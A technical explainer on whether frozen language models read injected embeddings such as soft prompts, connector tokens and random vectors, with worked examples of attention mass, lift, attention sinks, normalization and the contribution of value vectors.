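# Attention to Injected Embeddings as a Test of Whether a Frozen Language Model Reads Them

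## Frozen models and vectors that are not words

A language model normally converts each piece of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. Researchers sometimes bypass the table and supply their own vectors, such as the output of an image encoder or a task description learned by gradient descent rather than written in words. They often leave the model's weights unchanged, in which case the model is called *frozen*. A frozen model was not trained on the new vectors, so they may have no effect. A common way to check is to add up the *attention* that later positions in the sequence give to the injected vectors, and to treat a high total as a sign that the model reads them.

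Many projects freeze a model's original weights but train small extra matrices alongside them, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This training can adapt the model to the injected vectors, so the results may not hold for a strictly frozen model.

### Tokens, the residual stream and one attention head

A tokenizer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in the model's embedding matrix, called its *embedding*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes these embeddings. At each position, the embedding is the starting value of a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector. A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. After the last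 layer, another matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. Most of the models discussed here are *decoder-only*, meaning that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Carrying information between positions is the job of the attention heads, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each head has learned matrices that turn the stream at a position into three shorter vectors. The *query* belongs to the position that gathers information. The *key* determines how well another position matches that query, and the *value* is what the other position contributes. The formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) is still the standard one:

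$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. In an example with invented numbers, a sequence has three tokens, the word "Photo", an injected vector and a colon, and the colon's query is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
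| "Photo" | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0) |
| injected | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.33) |
| ":" | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The softmax turns the exponentials into weights by dividing each one by their sum, 11.11, so the weights add up to 1. The last column sums to (1.07, 0.42). An output matrix then maps this vector to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at the colon's position.

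*Attention mass* is the sum of the weights that chosen positions give to a group of tokens. In the example, the group contains only the injected vector, and its mass is 0.665, twice the even share of one third (an attention lift of 2). Yet the injected vector contributes only about a third as much to the result as "Photo" does, because its value vector is short. Queries and keys determine how much weight a token gets, while the value determines what that weight carries, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Ferrando and colleagues accordingly warn that attention weights alone do not account for the size of the vectors they multiply. A real model repeats the calculation in every head of every layer. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers of 32 heads.

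### What researchers inject

The best-known injected tokens are *soft prompts*. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) describes training them by putting about twenty vectors in front of the embedded input, running the frozen model, comparing its prediction with the target, and backpropagating the error to update only those vectors. For T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, as few as five vectors could be enough, or about 20 thousand trained numbers in all.

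Images enter the language model through a *connector*, a small trained network that turns each image patch into one soft token. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) paired three frozen language models with three frozen vision encoders and trained only the connector between them. For speech, *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) put a single trained matrix, with a normalization step on either side, between a frozen speech encoder and the frozen language model Gemma-3-4B. The combination transcribed clean recordings with a word error rate of 2.98%, against 4.05% for the speech encoder's own decoder. *The Gate Always Closes* (Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) computed a graph of spatial relations between image regions and condensed it into four soft tokens for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model with frozen weights supplemented by LoRA.

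*Compression embeddings* stand in for a stretch of text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) kept Llama-3.1-8B frozen and trained one vector per text until the model could regenerate the text from that vector. The model regenerated an average of 1,438 tokens per vector without error.

Other vectors come from inside a model. In latent reasoning, the model's hidden states go back in as input embeddings, in place of a written chain of thought. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) names COCONUT as an example, but COCONUT's designers trained the language model for this purpose, so it is not frozen. Steering skips the input layer. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers extracted vectors from a frozen model and added them to its hidden states, which pushed the output towards a chosen sentence. A steering vector is added to what the residual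 stream already holds at a position, so it has no position of its own.

### Three senses of out-of-distribution

People often call all such vectors out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the model's training inputs. They can differ in length, direction, or the kind of slot they fill.

The normal length of an embedding depends on the model. Kielian and colleagues measured the average length of a token embedding in six language models and found values from 1.03 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) to 80.7 (Gemma-2-2B), so a vector of ordinary length for one model can be 78 times too long for another. Farazi and colleagues' projected graph tokens had a length of about 24.6, roughly 36 times the 0.68 of text embeddings. Training a connector does not by itself remove the mismatch. In the frozen models of Krojer and colleagues, visual tokens were longer than text tokens. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports a length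 mismatch after the connector in every multimodal model it analysed, including KimiVL and GLM-4.1V, whose developers did not keep the language model frozen.

Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare directions, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The speech tokens of Kielian and colleagues had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.14 with the nearest word in the vocabulary. Their lengths ranged from about the average for a word vector to 12.9 times that, so a vector can have a normal length and still point nowhere near any word. Soft prompts stay closer to words. In five of the models in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), where training changed the prompt but not the model, the typical vector ended at a cosine of 0.25 to 0.34 with the word it had started from. That word was still its nearest neighbour in at least 84% of cases.

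Another experiment by Kielian and colleagues shows that the wrong length or the wrong direction can do damage alone. They replaced the input embeddings of frozen Gemma-3-4B with vectors mapped from a different model, Qwen3-4B, for every token the two vocabularies share. With a least-squares map and the usual length restored, Gemma scored 77.48% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, compared with 78.73% untouched. Setting the vectors to length 1 instead reduced the score to chance. A map that could only rotate the vectors reduced it nearly as far, to 53.86%, even though the vectors had the correct length and about 98% of held-out tokens still landed closest to their proper counterparts. The speech tokens are much further from any word than these mapped vectors, yet they work, presumably because they were trained through the frozen model itself. An unusual direction is therefore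 a poor predictor of whether a vector has an effect.

The remaining sense concerns the slot a vector occupies. During training, every input slot held a row of the embedding table, and every vector at a middle layer came out of the layers below it. A hidden state fed back in at the input breaks that pattern, whatever its length and direction. *From Noise to Diversity* comes close to testing the slot alone. It feeds models random vectors, drawn to match the mean and variance of the entries in the embedding table, and attributes the effects to attention having to absorb a "never-seen-before random position". The vectors' directions are also random, so the experiment does not separate the effect of an unfamiliar slot from that of an unfamiliar direction.

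### Four things that "the model reads it" can mean

A researcher who reports that a model reads an injected token may be making any of these claims:

- The vector holds information, so that someone could recover from it a property of the image or text behind it.
- Later tokens attend to it.
- Its presence changes the output, compared with the same input without it.
- Its specific content changes the output, compared with a different vector in the same slot.

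Only an effect of content counts as *use*. The four graph tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B (frozen weights plus trained LoRA, as above) show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. In the version considered here, Farazi and colleagues rescaled the tokens to the length of text embeddings and multiplied them by a *gate*, a single trained number that sets their strength. They then compared three conditions: the tokens at their trained strength, the slots filled with zeros, and no slots at all.

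The vectors can be inferred to hold information because they derive from image regions and from training losses that reward an embedding for reflecting which region lies inside which, though this is weaker evidence than a successful probe. The model clearly attends to the four slots, which drew about 40 times as much attention as an even spread would give them. It answered 53.2% of relational questions about images correctly with no slots and 49.9% with four zeroed ones, so the presence of the slots alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Filling them with the real content raised accuracy to 50.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. On a second test, which asks for the right caption out of two similar ones, content added 1.3 points. Across all the length-matched versions with a gate, content never changed accuracy by more than 1.5 points in either direction.

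A researcher who looked only at the attention would have concluded that the graph mattered a good deal. Its small effect may partly reflect the test images, which came without object boxes. Farazi and colleagues substituted a fixed six-by-six grid of regions, so the vectors may have carried less information than they did in training. When they forced the gate fully open, accuracy rose to 53.3%, so the model can respond to these vectors, though it barely does at the strength learned in training.

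A model can also use injected tokens and perform worse as a result. In a version without the length correction, the model used the tokens by the definition above, but content at the learned gate cut relational accuracy from 50.7% to 44.0%.

Injected vectors can change a strictly frozen model's accuracy even when they carry no learned content. *From Noise to Diversity* put freshly drawn random vectors before the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model used in a chat format it had not been tuned for. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 34.4% to 61.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same kind of prefix lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 85.8% to 76.3%. Researchers who compared a trained soft prompt only with an empty slot would therefore have attributed to its learned content a gain that random vectors could also produce.

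### Why attention became the usual check

Attention weights are used partly because they take little extra computation, since running the model once already produces them. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reads the weights to decide which parts of a prompt reached the output, took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. Removing or replacing tokens requires at least one more run for each change, plus a decision about what to put in their place. A probe requires labelled data and separate training.

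The better reason is that attention is the only way for information to move between positions in a decoder-only transformer, since normalization and feed-forward blocks act on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no attention layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Xu and colleagues proved this as a theorem and checked the proof by computer. A small change at an earlier position can reach a head's output through that position's value or key, and in both cases the effect is multiplied by the attention weight. If no chain of attention leads from an injected token to the output, a small change to the token has no effect on the output. The theorem supports treating attention as necessary for reading the token, but not as sufficient, because the same paper proves that a head can put nearly all its weight on a token while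 passing on nothing from it.

Even if attention to the injected embeddings is treated only as a necessary condition for reading them, the test must specify which attention counts, because information may reach the answer in more than one step. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of vision-language models, blocked attention from the answer position to the question and noted that the question's content could still arrive through intermediate tokens that had attended to it earlier. For ordinary text in Qwen3-8B, with no retraining, Xu and colleagues found that the direct step accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a passage. Some newer models also replace part of their attention layers with state-space layers, which move information between positions without producing attention weights.

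An injected vector can also sit at the position that predicts the next token, as when a soft prompt comes last in the input or a researcher adds a steering vector at the final token. The vector is then already in the residual stream from which the model computes its prediction, so it can change that prediction without any other position attending to it.

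## Computing the attention that injected tokens receive

A reported attention mass usually summarizes a very large number of separate attention weights. For example, Farazi and colleagues report that the graph tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B (frozen weights plus trained LoRA) receive about 40 times an even share of attention. This figure is an average over 32 layers of 32 heads each, the query positions on the answer side of the input, and 100 questions about images. A different choice of layers, heads, query positions or questions can make the same model look attentive or inattentive to the injected tokens.

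### From single weights to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the query positions, meaning the positions whose attention will count.
2. Run the model and extract each head's weights at those positions, after the softmax.
3. For each head and each query, add up the weights on the injected tokens.
4. Average over queries, heads and layers.
5. Average over examples.

Let $\alpha_{i,j}^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weight that query position $i$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and let $S$ be the set of injected positions. Step 3 gives the mass for one head and one query:

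$$m_i^{(\ell,h)}=\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{i,j}^{(\ell,h)}$$

With a set of queries $Q$, a set of layers $\Lambda$ and $H$ heads per layer, step 4 gives

$$M=\frac{1}{|Q|\,|\Lambda|\,H}\sum_{i\in Q}\;\sum_{\ell\in\Lambda}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}m_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

The weights of one head at one query sum to 1, so both $m$ and $M$ lie between 0 and 1. The scores before the softmax have no fixed scale, because adding 5 to every score in a head leaves all its weights unchanged.

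Some researchers sum attention weights over queries instead of averaging them, which gives a different quantity. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, computed both for ordinary text in Qwen3.5-9B, a frozen model with no injected tokens. For each answer token, they recorded the share of its attention that went to the question, which cannot exceed 1. For each question token, they recorded the total attention it received from all the answer tokens, which can exceed 1 and tends to grow with the length of the answer.

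### Choosing the queries

In a decoder-only model, positions before the injected tokens give them zero attention, whatever the tokens contain. Suppose ten injected vectors follow a 100-token prompt, and each of five answer positions gives them a combined 20% of its attention. Their average attention is 20% over the answer positions alone, but 0.95% if the researcher also counts the prompt positions. Counting the injected positions as queries inflates the average instead. For example, a vector at the start of the sequence can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1.

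Even among positions that can attend to the injected tokens, the result depends on which ones are measured. In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reason in six continuous vectors instead of written steps. They measured attention to the six vectors from the five positions that lead into the answer: a special marker, the words "The answer is", and a colon. They compared MUX with CODI, an earlier method of training models to reason in vectors, which they also applied with LoRA. Attention to the vectors was 17% higher in MUX than in CODI when averaged over the five positions, and 84% higher at the colon alone.

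The model predicts the first token of the answer at the colon, so the colon's attention is the closest to the output, but it misses any information that reaches the colon through "answer" or "is". Both sets of queries are valid, though they measure different routes by which information can reach the output.

Averaging attention over all the queries in a long generated text can hide a trend. *From Noise to Diversity* placed ten random vectors after the prompt of a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B, divided each written solution into five equal stretches, and measured attention to the vectors in each stretch. Attention to the random vectors declined over the solution, while attention to the question tokens stayed comparatively even. The paper excluded the final boxed answer because attention there may reflect the fixed answer format more than the reasoning.

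### One set of weights, five figures

A mass of 12% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens shared it and where the other 88% went. Take an invented example of one head at one query, with 100 visible tokens:

| Tokens | Number | Total weight | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Injected tokens | 20 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| Question | 10 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
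| Other text | 69 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

Researchers could summarize these weights in any of the following ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mass | 0.12 | 12% |
| Mass per token, relative to question tokens | 0.006 / 0.008 | 0.75 |
| Attention lift, or multiple of chance | 0.12 / (20/100) | 0.6 |
| Share of the attention on question and injected tokens | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) | 60% |
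| Lift with the first token left out | (0.12/0.40) / (20/99) | 1.5 |

Two researchers could report different results for the same head, each correct under the researcher's own definition of attention received. One could report that the injected tokens received 60% of the attention, and the other that they received 40% less than an even spread would have given them.

**Mass per token.** *From Noise to Diversity* divides the attention mass on the random vectors by the number of vectors, and does the same for the question tokens. As the generated text grows, the total attention of 1 is spread over more tokens, which tends to lower both figures. The question tokens therefore serve as a control for length. But the per-token figure doesn't reflect the size of the group. LLaVA-1.5, for example, represents an image as 576 tokens. If each received half as much attention as each token of a 20-token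 question, the image would still receive about 14 times as much attention as the question in total.

The "multiple of chance" that Farazi and colleagues report is the same ratio as the attention lift in MUX. Their four slots sat among about 615 tokens, so an even spread would have given them 0.65% of the attention. They received 26.1% on average, or 39.9 times as much.

Lift has a ceiling that depends on the length of the input, because the mass cannot exceed 1. For four slots among 615 tokens, the ceiling is about 154. The questions in the MUX training data average 55 tokens, so about 65 tokens are visible at the colon, six of them injected, and the ceiling is about 11. Lifts from inputs of very different lengths are therefore not comparable.

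The lifts that Suleymanzade and colleagues measured were all below 1:

| Query positions | MUX | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| All five before the answer | 0.633 | 0.542 |
| Colon only | 0.544 | 0.295 |

In both systems, the vectors received less attention than an even spread would have given them. At the colon, an even share is about 9.2%, so the lifts correspond to raw masses of roughly 5.0% for MUX and 2.7% for CODI. Suleymanzade and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MUX "more effectively utilizes its learned latent reasoning" than CODI does. The comparison of attention is reasonably fair, since both systems have the same base model and six vectors. Attention to the vectors was higher in MUX on 85.1% of test problems over the five positions, and on 91.8% at the colon. However, higher attention alone does not establish that MUX uses the vectors more effectively.

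A lift below 1 does not show neglect either, because an *attention sink* can lower the lift of the other tokens. Many models have such a sink, often the first token in the sequence, which receives much of the attention but adds little to the output. In the invented example, the first token receives 60% of the attention, which leaves the question tokens with a lift of 0.8 and the other text with 0.29. The injected tokens' lift of 0.6 is then about twice that of most of the text. Measuring the lift of the question tokens in MUX would show whether 0.633 is low for that model.

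**Leaving out the first token.** When the first token acts as an attention sink, every other token's share of attention shrinks. Suppose the first token's weight rises from 20% to 80%, while the injected tokens keep 30% of the remainder. Their mass falls from 24% to 6%. If they make up 20 of the 100 tokens, their lift falls from 1.2 to 0.3, even though their weight relative to the ordinary text hasn't changed. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights removes this effect. However, the rescaled figure doesn't show that the weight multiplying the injected tokens' value vectors fell by a factor of four.

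**Share relative to the question.** In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three systems that solve grade-school mathematics problems by generating vectors before the answer. Their own system, CALR, trains adapters on a frozen base model. RoT and DLR-SFT were also trained for this kind of reasoning, so the figures do not describe strictly frozen models. For each problem, Wei and colleagues divided the attention on the vectors by the total attention on the vectors and the question.

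| System | Mass on question | Mass on vectors | Vectors' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 39% |
| DLR-SFT | 0.72 | 0.05 | 6% |

The measure discards attention to everything else, which was 16% of the total in RoT and 23% in DLR-SFT. In a head where a sink received 99% of the attention, the vectors could have a share of 60% with a mass of only 0.6%.

The measure also doesn't account for the number of vectors. RoT has 32. DLR-SFT had six in the tests where Wei and colleagues replaced or deleted its vectors. If it also had six in the attention measurement, the attention mass per vector was about 1.0% in RoT and 0.8% in DLR-SFT. Most of the sixfold difference in share would then come from the number of vectors rather than from how much attention each one received.

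### What averaging hides

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose one of them gives 90% of its attention to four injected tokens, and the other 1,023 give them 0.1% each. The average is 0.19%, less than a third of the 0.65% the tokens would receive if attention were spread evenly. A researcher who looked only at the average could miss the one head that reads the injected tokens and conclude that the model ignores them.

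Averaging over layers can hide as much. Farazi and colleagues found that attention to the graph tokens depended heavily on depth. The table compares the gated version described earlier with a version that has the same length correction but no gate. Both use frozen base weights with trained LoRA. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Layer | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 29.6% | 17.5% |
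| 16 | 27.9% | 14.1% |
| 24 | 20.8% | 9.0% |
| 31 (last) | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Mean of all 32 | 26.1% | 13.5% |

The gated tokens receive about 45 times as much attention as expected by chance at layer 8, and about 7 times as much at the last layer. The choice of layer also changes which version receives more attention. Averaged over all layers, the gated tokens receive almost twice as much attention as the ungated ones, but in the last layer they receive little more than half as much.

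Suleymanzade and colleagues used only the last layer, so their ranking of MUX above CODI might not hold in the middle of the network. *From Noise to Diversity* excluded the last two layers, arguing that late layers mainly shape the output and that their attention gives little information about the reasoning. The decline in attention to its random vectors also appeared with those layers included, and other studies could benefit from the same check.

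The result also depends on whether we divide before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose four injected tokens receive 10% of the attention in a 40-token prompt and 10% in a 400-token prompt. The lifts are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. Dividing the average mass by the average even share gives 1.8 instead.

A similar problem arises when researchers average the scores that enter the softmax and then convert the result into an attention mass. If one head gives the injected tokens 50% and another gives them 0.1%, the average is about 25%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 3%. *From Noise to Diversity* reports average score differences between ordinary and random tokens, and cautions that the average mass generally can't be recovered from them.

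One remedy is to keep the heads separate. Liu and colleagues kept the mass for every layer and head and trained a classifier on these values to predict whether the frozen model's answer was correct. They also recorded the entropy of the weights within each span, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention and high when many share it. If two groups of injected tokens received the same mass, entropy would show whether it went to one vector or was spread evenly across the group.

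Reporting only the head with the most attention to the injected tokens is simpler but has its own bias, because at least one of 1,024 heads is likely to give a large weight to almost any group of tokens. The maximum is informative only when compared with the maximum for a comparable group, such as an equal number of question tokens.

### Getting the weights out of the model

Fast implementations often do not return the attention weights, because storing them all takes a lot of memory. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads in total, so a 4,096-token input produces about 19 billion attention weights. At two bytes each, they take up 39 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters.

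Fast kernels such as FlashAttention never hold the complete table of attention weights in memory. They work through the keys and values in blocks, keeping a running softmax denominator and a running weighted sum of the values, and discard each block's weights after using them. The output is the same apart from rounding.

For short inputs, the simplest solution is to switch to a slower implementation that builds the whole table. For long inputs, a researcher can save the queries and keys and recompute only the weights needed. Five query positions in the example above require about 24 million weights, or 47 megabytes. The saved queries and keys must already include the model's position encoding, or the recomputed weights will be wrong.

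A third method computes the attention mass without retrieving individual weights. The researcher runs the fast kernel a second time on the same queries and keys, but replaces each value vector with 1 at the injected positions and 0 everywhere else. The kernel returns the weighted sum of these values, which equals the attention mass. This result must stay out of the residual stream because it would disturb the later layers.

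### What a report must state

A reader needs the following to interpret an attention figure:

- **The queries.** Which positions count, and whether all of them come after the injected tokens.
- **The layers and heads.** Which ones the figure covers, in what order the researcher averaged and divided, and how much the mass varies from head to head.
- **The raw masses and token counts.** Both numbers for the injected tokens, the question, the first token and all other text. With these, a reader can work out every measure in the invented example for a given head and query.
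- **A reference group.** The same measurement for ordinary tokens in the same input, because an even spread is a poor guide to what a typical token receives when there is a sink.
- **The training.** Whether the model was strictly frozen, had trained adapters or was trained throughout. Training can change the queries and keys, and with them the attention, so a lift from an adapted model such as MUX is not a benchmark for a frozen one.

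## What sets the attention weight and what the attended vector contributes

The attention mass on a group of injected tokens depends on how many of them there are, how many other tokens the query can see, and how the scores of the two groups compare. *From Noise to Diversity* combines these in a formula that is exact for one head at one query. The formula leaves out the value vectors, so two groups with the same mass can have very different effects.

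### A formula for the mass

Let $L$ be the number of injected tokens and $n$ the number of ordinary tokens that the query can attend to. The softmax exponentiates each token's score. Let $R$ be the sum of these exponentials over the injected tokens and $S$ the sum over the ordinary ones. The total attention weight on the injected tokens is then $w=R/(R+S)$.

The *score gap* $g$ compares the average exponential in the two groups:

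$$g=\log\frac{S}{n}-\log\frac{R}{L}$$

Solving for $S$ gives $S=ne^{g}R/L$. When this replaces $S$ in the expression for $w$, $R$ cancels:

$$w=\frac{R}{R+ne^{g}R/L}=\frac{L}{L+ne^{g}}$$

With ten injected tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Ordinary tokens ($n$) | Score gap ($g$) | Attention mass | Attention lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 4.8% | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.14 |
| 200 | −2 | 27% | 5.7 |
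| 2,000 | 0 | 0.5% | 1 |

A gap of zero always gives a lift of 1. The lift is above 1 when injected tokens have a higher average exponentiated score than ordinary tokens, and below 1 when they have a lower one. The exponential magnifies small differences in score. Moving the gap from 2 to −2 raises the mass 40-fold, while increasing the amount of text tenfold cuts it to about a tenth.

The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the attention mass. In LLaVA-1.5-7B (frozen weights plus trained LoRA), four graph tokens out of about 615 tokens received 26.1% of the attention. A single head with that mass on the graph tokens would have a gap of about −4, so the average exponential would be about 54 times as large for a graph token as for an ordinary one.

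Because $g$ averages exponentials, a single attention sink can dominate it. Suppose all 200 ordinary tokens and all ten injected tokens have a score of 0, so that $g$ is 0. If the first ordinary token's score rises to 6, the average exponential of the ordinary tokens' scores rises from 1 to 3. This raises $g$ to 1.1 and reduces the attention mass on the injected tokens from 4.8% to 1.6%.

### The decline during generation

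Each token the model generates adds one to $n$, while $L$ stays fixed. Attention to injected tokens therefore falls as the text grows, unless their scores rise relative to those of the other tokens.

*From Noise to Diversity* measured both the gap and the attention in its experiment with ten random vectors in a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging the results over heads and 500 problems.

| Layers, from shallow to deep | Gap in the first fifth of the solution | Gap in the last fifth |
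|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 2.56 | 6.74 |
| 20–40% | 2.45 | 3.26 |
| 40–60% | 3.47 | 3.17 |
| 60–80% | 3.70 | 3.59 |
| 80–100% | 4.34 | 9.75 |

The decline seems to have different causes at different depths, although the gaps are averages and can only indicate this. In the deepest layers, the average gap grew by 5.4. For a head with exactly that change, $e^g$ would grow more than 200-fold, a far larger effect than that of the extra text. Between 40% and 80% of the depth, the gap fell slightly, so any decline in attention there must come mainly from the growing number of tokens. Attention to the random vectors also declined over the solution in two other frozen models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

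All the average gaps are positive, so by this measure the random vectors scored lower than ordinary text. An attention sink could account for part of this, because the paper counts every visible token that is not a random vector as ordinary, including the first token in the sequence.

The influence of the vectors can outlast the attention to them. They receive the most attention while the model is choosing its opening words, and those words stay in the context for the rest of the solution. With 20 random vectors after the prompt, a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct assigned 21.9% of its first-token probability to tokens outside its usual top ten. Complete solutions also differed more in meaning, as the average cosine distance between two solutions to the same problem was 0.061 without the vectors and 0.088 with them. Measuring attention only near the end of the solution would show little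 sign of this influence.

### Why a longer vector need not win attention

A score is a dot product, so doubling the length of a key doubles the score. An embedding much longer than those of ordinary words might therefore be expected to dominate the softmax, at least in heads where its score is positive. For example, the uncorrected graph tokens of Farazi and colleagues are 36 times as long as text embeddings (24.6 against 0.68).

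Most current language models prevent this by normalizing each vector before computing its query, key and value. A common method is RMSNorm, which divides a vector $h$ by the root mean square of its $D$ entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/D+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each entry by its own learned constant from $\gamma$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $h$ becomes 36 times longer, the numerator and denominator both grow about 36-fold, so the result barely changes.

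LLaVA-1.5-7B has vectors of 4,096 entries and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001. Before the multiplication by $\gamma$, normalization changes the length of a graph token from 24.6 to 64.0 and that of a text embedding from 0.68 to 61.3, reducing the gap from 36-fold to about 4%. The value vector is computed from the same normalized input, so the graph token's value vector is not 36 times longer either.

Measurements by Farazi and colleagues also count against the idea that longer vectors attract more attention. In the version without length correction, training left the gate at 0.005, and the four tokens received 24.0% of the attention. Opening the gate fully made the vectors about 190 times longer, and the attention they received fell to 7.3%. Neither this result nor the paper's own account of normalization supports the suggestion in its supplementary discussion that tokens with large magnitudes force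 the model to attend to them.

Normalization also strengthens very short vectors. If the tokens had a length of 24.6 before the gate, a gate of 0.005 reduced it to about 0.13, but the normalized vector would still be about half as long as with the gate fully open. A nearly closed gate can therefore still pass much of the signal, which may help explain why these tokens lowered the model's accuracy. Even a vector of zeros can receive attention. In LLaVA's first layer its key is zero, so its score is 0, and the softmax gives it more weight than any token with a negative score.

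With differences in vector length mostly removed, attention scores depend mainly on direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows how this produces attention sinks among ordinary tokens. At certain tokens, a few entries of the residual stream become enormous. After normalization, these entries dominate the vector, so these tokens end up with nearly the same vector. In the heads that form sinks, the keys computed from this vector lie close to other tokens' queries and receive high scores.

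A few very large entries can affect attention indirectly by changing the vector's direction. Multiplying a whole embedding by 36 leaves its direction unchanged. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) likewise concludes that very large vectors in the residual stream play only a limited direct role in what attention and feed-forward blocks compute.

**What the residual stream keeps.** The blocks work on a normalized copy, while the residual stream itself keeps its original length. Every layer then adds its output to the stream, and the same addition turns a long vector much less than a short one. *The Unseen Bias* gives the angle of the turn as

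$$\tan\theta=\frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert+C\cos\phi}$$

where $C$ is the length of the layer's output and $\phi$ is its angle to the stream. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle. A text embedding of length 0.68 turns by 56 degrees, and a graph token of length 24.6 by only 2.3 degrees.

*The Unseen Bias* argues that this slowness can reduce attention to oversized image tokens. A question's tokens change direction quickly as they pass through the layers, but the image tokens turn too little to match them, so relevant parts of the image get lower attention scores than they would if the image tokens had a normal length. The proof assumes that every token in a layer receives an update of the same length at the same angle, and that the tokens turn in random directions.

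The measurements support the first half of the argument. Image tokens changed direction less from layer to layer than text tokens did in all the models examined. The difference was smaller in models such as KimiVL, where image tokens had about 5.6 times the norm of text embeddings, compared with 66 times in Qwen-2.5-VL. The developers had trained these language models on images, so a strictly frozen model might behave differently.

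Farazi and colleagues attribute the poor answers from their uncorrected tokens to the residual stream. They argue that a token whose vector starts 36 times too long remains dominated by its original content at every later layer. That content can reach other positions only through value vectors, which are computed from the normalized copy. The other positions therefore receive nearly the same direction at every layer, rather than an enormous vector.

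The first few layers can overwrite a vector that is too short. This may be why Gemma-3-4B fell to chance when Kielian and colleagues set its input vectors to length 1.

### What the injected tokens add to a head's output

*From Noise to Diversity* splits a head's output, the weighted sum of the value vectors, into two parts:

$$o=(1-w)\,\tilde{o}+\eta,\qquad \eta=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\alpha_j v_j$$

Here $\tilde{o}$ is what the head would output if the ordinary tokens shared all the attention in their existing proportions. The injected part, $\eta$, is the weighted sum of the injected tokens' value vectors $v_j$.

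A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and no value vector is longer than the longest one. This gives an upper limit on the injected part:

$$\lVert\eta\rVert\le\sum_{j=1}^{L}\alpha_j\lVert v_j\rVert\le w\,\max_j\lVert v_j\rVert$$

Consider two invented heads, in both of which $\tilde{o}$ has a length of 1:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on injected tokens | 30% | 2% |
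| Length of each injected value vector | 0.02 | 20 |
| Greatest possible length of the injected part | 0.006 | 0.4 |
| Length of the ordinary part after rescaling | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Head B gives the injected tokens a fifteenth as much attention as head A does, yet those tokens can contribute up to 67 times as much to head B's output as to head A's. Ranking the heads by attention mass would therefore misorder them by how much the injected tokens contribute to their outputs.

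The injected part can also be much smaller than the limit. If two injected tokens have equal weights and opposite value vectors, they cancel, and the injected part is zero at any attention mass. A high mass therefore doesn't guarantee a large contribution, although a low mass does guarantee a small direct contribution from that head when the value vectors are known to have moderate length.

Head A still changes, because the injected tokens take attention away from the ordinary ones. If $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of the injected value vectors, then $\eta=w\bar{v}$, and the difference from $\tilde{o}$ is

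$$o-\tilde{o}=w(\bar{v}-\tilde{o})$$

In head A, $\bar{v}$ is close to zero, so the output shrinks by about 30%. If the value vectors in head B all point the same way, its output changes by about 0.4. The two changes are similar in size, but head A's output has lost ordinary content and gained almost nothing. Any vector with the same key and a negligible value would have had the same effect. This is one way injected tokens can affect a model even when their value vectors are close to zero.

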